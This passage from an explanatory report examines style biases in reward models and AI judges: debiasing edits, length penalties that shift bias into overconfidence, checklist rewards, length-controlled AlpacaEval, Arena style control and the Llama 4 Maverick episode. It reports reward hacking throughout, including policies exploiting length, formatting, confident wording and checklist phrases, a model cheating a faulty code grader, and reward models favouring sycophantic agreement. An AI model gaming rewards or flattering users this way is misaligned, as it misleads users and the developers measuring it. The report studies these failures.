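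h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, none of it remains. If the last layer is linear, with weights *w*, the reward changes to

r′ = r − α (p · h)(p · w)

The edit resembles a length penalty, with *p* · *h* in place of the number of tokens. The size and sign of the penalty come from *p* · *w*, which measures how strongly the reward model favours or penalises that direction. The edit therefore lowers the scores of wordy answers if the model favours them and raises the scores if it penalises them.

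The table summarises the results.

| Bias | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favoured wordy answers, several newer models penalised them | Much smaller |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer was hedged | Smaller in all five models |
| Position | Preference varied by 2 to 28 percent with an option's place in a list | Smaller in three models |
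| Sycophancy | Models sided with a mistaken user in 24 to 63 percent of cases | Wrong agreement fell only with losses elsewhere |
| Familiar model style | Scores correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of certain language models | No edit reported; the researchers describe this bias as entangled with content |

For the length test, the researchers generated a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of about the same length and a wordy correct answer for each maths problem. A reward model should choose each correct answer over the wrong one equally often. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the researchers think this introduced a preference for short ones.

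The test of uncertainty put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. After the edit, each model still scored direct answers higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, but scored hedged answers higher where it couldn't, which is better than rewarding caution on every question.

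Developers have to tune the strength of the edit for each reward model. In a related test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether the models favoured high confidence on the questions they judged correctly. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

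The edits had little effect on general accuracy. The models' average score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent after the length edit and stayed at 70.1 percent after the uncertainty edit. The researchers had set a generous limit of five points for an acceptable loss, and the measured losses were well below it.

They also used the edited models to choose the best of 64 answers to each request. On AlpacaEval, the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same request fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-corrected win rate improved for four of the five models. For this test they had to find a new direction using AlpacaEval answers, so one direction may not suit every kind of request.

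Sycophancy was harder to remove. The researchers used only questions that each reward model judged correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, agreed with a wrong suggestion 24 percent of the time. The Allen Institute's model agreed with a wrong suggestion 58 percent of the time and a correct one 99.6 percent of the time. An edit could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. The models seem to represent both kinds of agreement similarly, so removing one direction affects both.

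### Editing smaller parts

Sun and colleagues tried to remove only the preference for Markdown. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, for example, responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. With 500 pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown, they found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to it. They then set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

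Across six Llama-based reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on hard cases but fell by 5.1 points on easy cases and 1.0 on normal ones. The method does not require training the reward model, but it needs a sparse autoencoder that suits the underlying language model, and few models have a publicly available one.

The same study also tested a cruder edit, which subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain answers at each edited layer. Skywork's hard score rose from 47.3 to 81.5 percent, but its easy score fell from 88.9 to 20.8 and its normal score from 74.9 to 54.0. The fall in the normal score means the edit damaged the model's judgement of content as well as its preference for formatting.

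*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* proposes CIRM, a method that adjusts individual neurons in a reward model. It looks for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the request. It then fixes these neurons at their median values, so that they contribute the same amount to every answer's score. The method changes fewer than 2 percent of a model's neurons. It raised GRM's hard score from 45.7 to 47.6 percent, but FsfairX's fell slightly, from 49.8 to 49.0 percent.

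CIRM had better results in training. When FsfairX labelled the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fixing the neurons raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate from 49.7 to 51.2 percent and the length-corrected win rate from 37.8 to 39.5. The study describes such improvements as free of trade-offs, but with GRM and Gemma-2-9b-it, both the ordinary win rate and the MT-Bench score fell slightly.

### When style carries information

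In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues corrected the training data instead of the finished reward model. They trained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork preference pairs and sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the versions that predicted a pair well also did well on RM-Bench's hard cases, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on hard cases. They used these relationships to calculate a weight for every pair, swapped the preferred and rejected answers wherever the weight was negative, and retrained the model.

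The researchers tried two targets. The simple one was a higher loss on easy cases and a lower loss on normal and hard ones. The detailed one had separate goals for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety request. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
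| Simple target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Detailed target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the simple target, the model gained as much on hard cases as it lost on easy ones, so the overall average hardly changed. Part of this shift was deliberate, since the target included worse results on easy cases, and part would result from removing a style bonus by any method.

The hard score rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent on chat but stayed at about 29 percent on code. However, the model could barely tell working code from faulty code even when the styles matched, with a normal score of about 52 percent.

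On harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, the easy score fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The normal score also fell, from 92.2 to 75.4 percent, so the model had lost useful evidence as well as a misleading shortcut. In these comparisons, the correct answer helps the user and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually short, so length is good evidence of which answer is correct.

Wang and colleagues traced the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The simple target had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for all pairs, and reversed the labels of 27 percent of them. When the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained, the fall on easy cases shrank from 44 to 13 points, while the overall gain on hard cases remained. Because of this retraining, their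 evidence of a cause is stronger than any OpenAI published for either of its investigations.

The detailed target avoided most of the damage on harmless requests but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. For both targets, the researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights and to measure the result, so the gains on RM-Bench may overstate the improvement. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it isn't fully independent either.

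Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, before any retraining. A developer can, to some extent, reuse weights calculated for one model on another. With the simple target, weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma raised the hard score by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

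### A length penalty that moved the problem

A correction can also succeed on the feature it targets and make another one worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model and subtracting a length penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − λ × tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models for each value. The table compares the results with no penalty (λ = 0) and with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

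| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA asks factual questions without answer choices. Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen shorter answers and no loss of accuracy. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes in both.

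The proposed explanation is that hedges use up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and that reward models already tend to favour confident wording. The policy can therefore recover some of its lost reward by sounding more certain. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers gave the model less room to work out the answer. The experiment also covers only one small policy and one reward model.

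A length penalty could also make sycophancy more common. Lamparth and colleagues had eight models respond to Reddit posts by people who, in other users' judgement, had behaved badly. Among 14,375 responses, those that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts, probably because disagreement needs more explanation. However, the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

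### What a fixed test set can't show

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of a correction by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original. They check whether the answers actually improved and whether any other unwanted surface feature changed.

| Real quality of answers | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changed |
|---|---|---|
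| Improved | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

There is a proof that no test using only a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success, with or without a side effect, from substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so the outcome depends on what the reference model tends to write, and the test set contains no information about that.

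Suppose a reward model used to favour long answers, and a correction now makes a short answer score half a point more than a long one. The score doesn't reflect whether the short answer is right. The table uses invented figures, in percent of answers, to show how training with β = 0.2 would change two reference models.

| Answer | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
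| Long and correct | 50 | 8 | 50 | 8 |
| Short and correct | 45 | 83 | 5 | 9 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 5 | 9 | 45 | 83 |

Models A and B both become concise, but A remains mostly correct while B becomes mostly wrong. The corrected reward model is the same in both cases, so it gets the same score on RM-Bench or any other fixed set.

Ranking tests also miss changes of scale. If a correction doubles every score, the reward model still ranks all answers in the same order and its accuracy stays the same. But doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so the policy will drift further from the reference model.

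The team then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show success in this sense. Five, including the work of Bu and colleagues, showed real quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve others measured an improvement in the policy's answers but did not report whether other surface features had changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the real quality of the policy's answers.

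These counts mean that the published results can't rule out a side effect by the standard the reviewers proposed, not that the methods failed. Lamparth and Fein also led *One Bias After Another*, one of the works they reviewed. In their new tests, that paper's linear edit improved results for four of five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

### Checking the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing what a policy writes under the corrected reward. A developer can run best-of-*n* sampling or a short round of reinforcement learning with both the original and the corrected reward model, then compare the answers. The comparison should include correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy. The developer should repeat the comparison with at least two reference models from different families and report how much the correction changed the scale of the scores.

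Even this check covers only the features the developer measures. A policy could pass it and still overuse a metaphor, as the GPT-5 models did with goblins. The check also takes much more compute than running a benchmark on a reward model, although best-of-*n* sampling requires no training.

Liu and colleagues carry out part of such a check in *BIASREDUCER*. Their method edits only the reward model's last-layer weights. It estimates how strongly the scores in a new dataset depend on attributes such as length, formatting and confidence, then applies the most relevant edits. It needs no preference labels for the new dataset. On RM-Bench's hard cases, it raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5 to 60.8 percent.

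The researchers then used GRPO to train two policies, one with one of the original reward models and the other with the edited version of that model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
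| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Here the policies became less wordy without becoming more sycophantic, and their quality ratings were as good or better, a more encouraging result than that of the plain length penalty. However, the table doesn't include confidence or factual accuracy, the two things that got worse in the GRPO experiment with that penalty. An AI judge's quality rating may not reveal such a loss, because confident errors can look like good answers.

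### Replacing the overall score with specific checks

All of these corrections keep a single score for the whole answer. A developer can instead write a list of requirements for each request, check them separately and combine the results:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets requirement *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the requirement's weight. The list of requirements is called a checklist, or a rubric if it also describes levels of quality.

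Suppose a user asks for an email of at most 80 words that declines an invitation without giving a reason. A program can count the words, and an AI judge can check the other requirements.

| Requirement | Checked by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Has at most 80 words | Program | 1 |
| Clearly declines | AI judge | 3 |
| Gives no reason | AI judge | 2 |
| Is polite | AI judge | 1 |

A polite, clear email of 70 words that mentions a busy week scores 5/7, or 0.71. Adding bold text or a second paragraph of good wishes can't raise the score, because neither is a requirement. The developer can also see which requirement the email failed, whereas a reward model gives only an overall score. However, someone, or another language model, has to write a suitable list of requirements for each request, and a judge has to check each one instead of giving a single score.

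A policy can learn to exploit a checklist too. If a list for medical questions requires a mention of possible risks, one stock sentence about consulting a doctor may satisfy the judge, and the policy may learn to add it to every answer. A long list also rewards answers that touch on every item briefly, even when the user needs one point explained properly. Anything missing from the list earns no reward, so an email that met all four requirements above could still address the wrong person.

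Checking outputs with a program leaves less room for a judge's taste, but the results are only as reliable as the program. InstructGPT's bullet points on the job market contained a factual error but would have passed a format checker, and Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming problems when the grader was faulty.

An AI judge's own preferences may also affect how it scores each requirement. It might accept a claim as accurate because it is worded confidently, or rate an explanation as clearer because it has headings. Narrow questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Lamparth and colleagues' argument about fixed test sets covers rubric scores and program-checked rewards as well as ordinary reward models. A developer who switches to checklists therefore still has to examine the trained policy's answers, including features that aren't on the checklist.

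## Judging the result with style held constant

After training a policy, a developer usually measures its win rate against an earlier model, with people or a language model as the judge. If the judge prefers the same style that the reward model scores highly, a higher win rate doesn't show that the answers have become more useful. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with length as the only reward, and those policies won most of their comparisons.

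A model's win rate can rise without training if the prompt asks for more detail. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's 805 requests normally, as concisely as possible, and in as much detail as possible. The judge, also a GPT-4 Turbo model, compared the concise and detailed answers with the normal ones. The concise answers won 22.9 percent of comparisons and the detailed ones 64.3 percent. Some of the added detail was probably useful, so style may not explain the whole difference. But a developer who saw a rise from 50 to 64 percent after training couldn't tell from that number alone whether the model had learned anything except to write more.

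### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, which in simplified notation is

P(model preferred to baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + ψ × γₓ)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, which is GPT-4 Turbo. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across requests. The weight φ measures how much length affects the judge. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the request, where γₓ is how hard request *x* is for the baseline and ψ is how much that affects the model's result. The tanh function makes large differences in length count only slightly more than moderate ones. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, and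 two becomes 0.96.

The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term and averages what remains over all requests:

adjusted win rate = average of σ(θ + ψ × γₓ)

A model compared with itself still gets a win rate of 50 percent, and swapping the two models still turns 40 percent into 60. With the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers scored 41.9 percent and its detailed ones 51.6.

The table shows some of the changes on the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024.

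| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | 5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |

On the raw leaderboard, a small Mistral model with DPO and best-of-16 sampling had more than twice the win rate of GPT-4's June 2023 version. With length controlled, their win rates were level. Preference-trained open models fell the most in rank, which fits the suspicion that their developers had, deliberately or not, exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

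A developer can also game the adjusted score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the good ones that were already about as long as the baseline's. Short answers then nearly always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. This raised the score from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Penalising large values of φ reduced it to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw figure.

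### From 60 percent to 54

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 1,000 requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, all requests are equally hard, and each of the new model's answers is either the same length as the old model's (*d* = 0) or longer by a fixed proportion (*d* = 1). The figures are invented.

| New model's answer | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer (*d* = 1) | 600 | 384 | 64% |
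| Same length (*d* = 0) | 400 | 216 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

The regression is P(new model preferred) = σ(θ + φ*d*), where *d* is 1 when the new model's answer is longer and 0 when the answers are equal in length. At equal length, the win rate of 54 percent gives θ = log(0.54/0.46), or 0.16. For the longer answers, θ + φ = log(0.64/0.36), or 0.58, so φ is 0.42. Setting *d* to zero for all 1,000 comparisons gives a predicted win rate of σ(0.16), or 54 percent. The new model's overall win rate was 60 percent, so six points of its ten-point lead over an even split were associated with length.

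With only two lengths, the developer could read this result from the table. Real answers can differ in length by any amount, and the regression uses all of them to estimate the result when the difference is zero.

The adjustment also makes the result less certain. The raw win rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points. The adjusted rate depends on the 400 comparisons at equal length and has a margin of about 5 points. The new model may therefore be no better than the old one at equal length.

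### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The same idea works for votes by people. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, adds style to the leaderboard's rating model. The leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score β for each language model instead of one for each answer. Style control adds four terms:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

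The features *z* compare two answers on length in tokens and on the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, (A − B)/(A + B), which LMSYS then rescales to make the weights comparable. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). All models share four weights γ, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length weight for each model.

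*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by LMArena (a later name for the same leaderboard), repeated the analysis with extra terms for emoji and tone. The table gives the fitted weights from both analyses.

| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
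| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Length has by far the largest effect. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an equally good one has a 56 percent chance of beating it. For an answer that is one standard deviation higher in its use of lists, the chance is 51 percent. The weight for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

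These weights look small, but many models on the leaderboard had similar scores, so style control moved some of them many places in the ranking. The table shows their ranks in August 2024. Models with similar scores can share a rank.

| Model | Raw rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
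| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting changed the rankings of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini more than controlling for length did, even though length has the largest weight. This is probably because these models differed from other models more in formatting than in length. On difficult prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

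For the 2025 analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, suggests that many of the very negative answers were written for users who had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Those users requested a harsh tone, but an adjustment for tone counts it as style rather than as part of the answer's quality.

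The leaderboard still uses style control in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* describes it as an extension of the ordinary ratings, and Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking has used unadjusted ratings by default since August 2025, because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for votes from a new kind of session. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model had when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns.

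A separate Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to try again. A pleasing answer may influence these actions less than it influences a vote, although a user can also download a bad file.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025, its announcement included the score of "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had entered that version on the leaderboard as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and it was different from the model people could download.

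LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. One reader of the newsletter thezvi wrote a mocking recipe for winning on LMArena, whose first step was to praise the user.

LMArena also added the released version to the leaderboard. It ranked 32nd, according to an April 11 X post included in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

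heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat. The article adds that the leaderboard's rules did not expressly forbid customised models. In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena promised to change its policies to prevent similar confusion.

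The two versions' ranks show how much a developer can gain on a leaderboard by optimising for voters. The released model was reasonably capable for its time. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks it 15th on an index of benchmark scores, out of the 101 models Epoch was tracking when the model was released. Epoch and LMArena list different models, so the two ranks aren't directly comparable.

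It is less clear how much of the gap came from style, because Meta's customisation may also have improved the content of the answers. The experimental version dropped in rank when LMArena controlled for length, formatting, emoji and tone together, which is evidence that style contributed. But emoji, the feature that stood out most in its answers, had a weight of only −0.004, so voters apparently neither rewarded nor punished emoji once the regression included tone.

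Developers can still test several unreleased versions on Arena under codenames. If a company tests ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will probably be too high, because the winner was likely lucky. Since September 2025, if a model was first tested anonymously, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until the model collects enough new votes after its release.

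### AI judges can agree with people and still be wrong

AlpacaEval's AI judge ranks models much as people do. Dubois and colleagues compared its rankings of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes. The rank correlation was 0.94 using the raw win rate and 0.98 using the adjusted one, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

A judge that agrees with people may still not recognise better answers, since people may have the same weaknesses. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) compared AI judges' preferences with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of existing tests with more concrete measures, and found no correlation with safety, knowledge or instruction-following. The study concludes that the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. This is compatible with the 0.98 correlation if voters and AI judges both reward style. Some of the mismatch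 may also be legitimate, because knowledge tests don't measure whether an explanation is clear or a story is good.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested judges more directly by planting flaws in machine-written answers. Crowdworkers, experts and language models then compared the answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

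*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) first used LLMBar, a test that gives a preferred and a rejected answer for each instruction, to check whether answers followed their instructions. The researchers found its preference labels unreliable for this because the preferred answer may still break an instruction. They then built VIFBench, a set of 820 answers that labels each requirement separately.

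A second judge helps with a model's known preference for its own writing. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models. Claude 3 Opus's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 40.4 percent when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 43.3 percent when Claude 3 Opus judged. All three judges ranked the models in the same order. However, a judge from another company may favour the same style. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the more sycophantic answer.

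### Tests that need no judge

Tests scored by a program avoid the influence of a judge's tastes. IFEval is the best-known set of instructions that a program can check, but developers have been able to train for it since 2023. IFBench, from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), replaces those instructions with new ones that models are unlikely to have been trained on. It covers 58 kinds of instruction, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

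Most models had overfitted to a small set of instructions and had difficulty with the new ones in IFBench. A model trained on thousands of word limits might therefore obey one every time but fail at an unfamiliar rule that is no harder. If a policy's IFEval score rises and its IFBench score doesn't, the developer has probably taught it a few particular formats. IFBench remained hard even for models the researchers had trained specifically to follow checkable instructions. Because the test is now public, developers can train for it too, which will make it less useful as a test of unfamiliar instructions.

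*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes MulDimIF, a larger set of 1,200 test requests at four levels of difficulty, for which a program can check the responses.

All these tests leave out requests that a program can't check, such as one for a tactful email. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* acknowledges this limit and adds that some of its instructions may seem unnatural because they had to be checkable. An answer can also follow the instructions and still be false.

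FollowBench also tests whether models follow instructions about content, situation and style, and uses a language model to check their responses. This covers more of what users want, but the judge model's preferences can again affect the score.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

The main objection to both adjustments is that a better answer often needs to be longer. In the invented example, suppose the 600 longer answers were all replies to how-to questions and won because they included steps that the old model had left out. The 60 percent would then be a fair measure of the new model, but the regression would still give 54, because it can't separate the effect of the added steps from the effect of the added length.

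LMSYS accepts this point. It gives the example of a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes a model's answer both longer and more likely to be correct. It described its analysis as observational and hoped to follow it with randomised trials. Dubois and colleagues likewise call equal length a simplifying assumption.

One reply is that adjusted AlpacaEval scores agree better with human votes than the raw scores do. This is a good argument against the raw scores from AlpacaEval's judge, which seems to have favored length more than people did. It doesn't show that length should get no credit, since the human votes weren't adjusted for style and voters like longer answers too.

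A stronger reply is to make the answers equal in length. The developer can ask both models to answer in at most 150 words of plain text and have the judge compare those answers. If both models use about the same number of words, the new model can win only with better content or clearer writing. The result may not carry over to requests that need a long answer, so the developer should repeat the comparison with a higher limit.

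A developer can report both the raw and adjusted win rates. The raw rate better predicts which answers people will choose as written, while the adjusted rate better shows whether they would still have a reason to choose those answers if the styles matched.

### Measurements to take together

A few measurements together can usually separate substance from style, though no single one can. The developer should give the same requests to the models from before and after training, then take all the measurements in the table. The last two columns describe the results to expect if only substance or only style has improved.

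| Measurement | Better substance | More pleasing style |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate, with each pair judged in both orders | Rises | Rises |
| Win rate adjusted for length and formatting | Rises | Stays near 50% |
| Win rate under a shared word limit, in plain text | Rises | Stays near 50% |
| Accuracy on questions with known answers | Rises where training covered the subject | Stays level or falls |
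| IFEval and IFBench | Both rise if training covered instructions | Little change |
| Factual errors found by people who look up each claim | Fewer | No change, or more |
| Length, lists, bold text, praise and stated confidence | Little change | Rise |

The people checking facts need enough time and knowledge, because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in confident answers. A sample of 100 answers is a reasonable start, though it will detect only large changes.

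Real training usually changes both substance and style, so the results will be mixed. If the adjusted win rate stays flat while accuracy rises and factual errors fall, the longer answers probably contain useful material and the adjustment has removed the credit for it. If the adjusted win rate rises while accuracy falls, the judge may be responding to a feature that the regression left out, such as confident wording, and the developer should add that feature and refit the regression.

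## Reproducing an assistant in the open, stage by stage

In November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024). Outsiders who want to know what each stage of training contributes therefore have to build their own assistant from a base model and measure it after every stage.

### Copying ChatGPT

The cheapest way to build an assistant is to collect answers from an existing one and use them as demonstrations. In early 2023, two teams did this with Meta's LLaMA base models. Alpaca was trained on answers from an OpenAI model, though LIMA later beat it with far fewer demonstrations. Vicuna was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Its developers claimed that it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that open models had nearly caught up.

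Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested that conclusion by making their own copies. They combined about 50,000 conversations from the sharing site ShareGPT with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from two Discord servers. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

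About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. The test excluded requests about code, which crowdworkers couldn't judge reliably. They rated roughly 70 percent of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More imitation data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger base model raised them.

On tests with known answers, however, the copies did no better than their base models in general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. The table compares their answers with ChatGPT's. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, as a practical ceiling.

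| Measure | LLaMA base model | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The copies had fully learned the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, but they never learned enough to justify it. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best copy wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

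Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked better than imitating it broadly. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia. Training on these raised LLaMA-13B's score on the test from 20 to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. Training on the general conversations instead lowered the score from 20 to 15.

Some of both changes may come from the form of the answers, as with InstructGPT's losses on DROP and SQuAD, because Natural Questions requires an exact match and the narrow data consisted of answers a few words long. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational data conflicted with the tests.

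They concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation. Matching ChatGPT broadly would need far more and more varied data, perhaps on a scale closer to pre-training.

### What later distillation changed

Training one model on another's outputs is a form of distillation. By 2025, developers were distilling models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and the resulting models became good at solving problems. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, OpenThinker3-7B went through only SFT but scored 94.5 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 87.9 percent.

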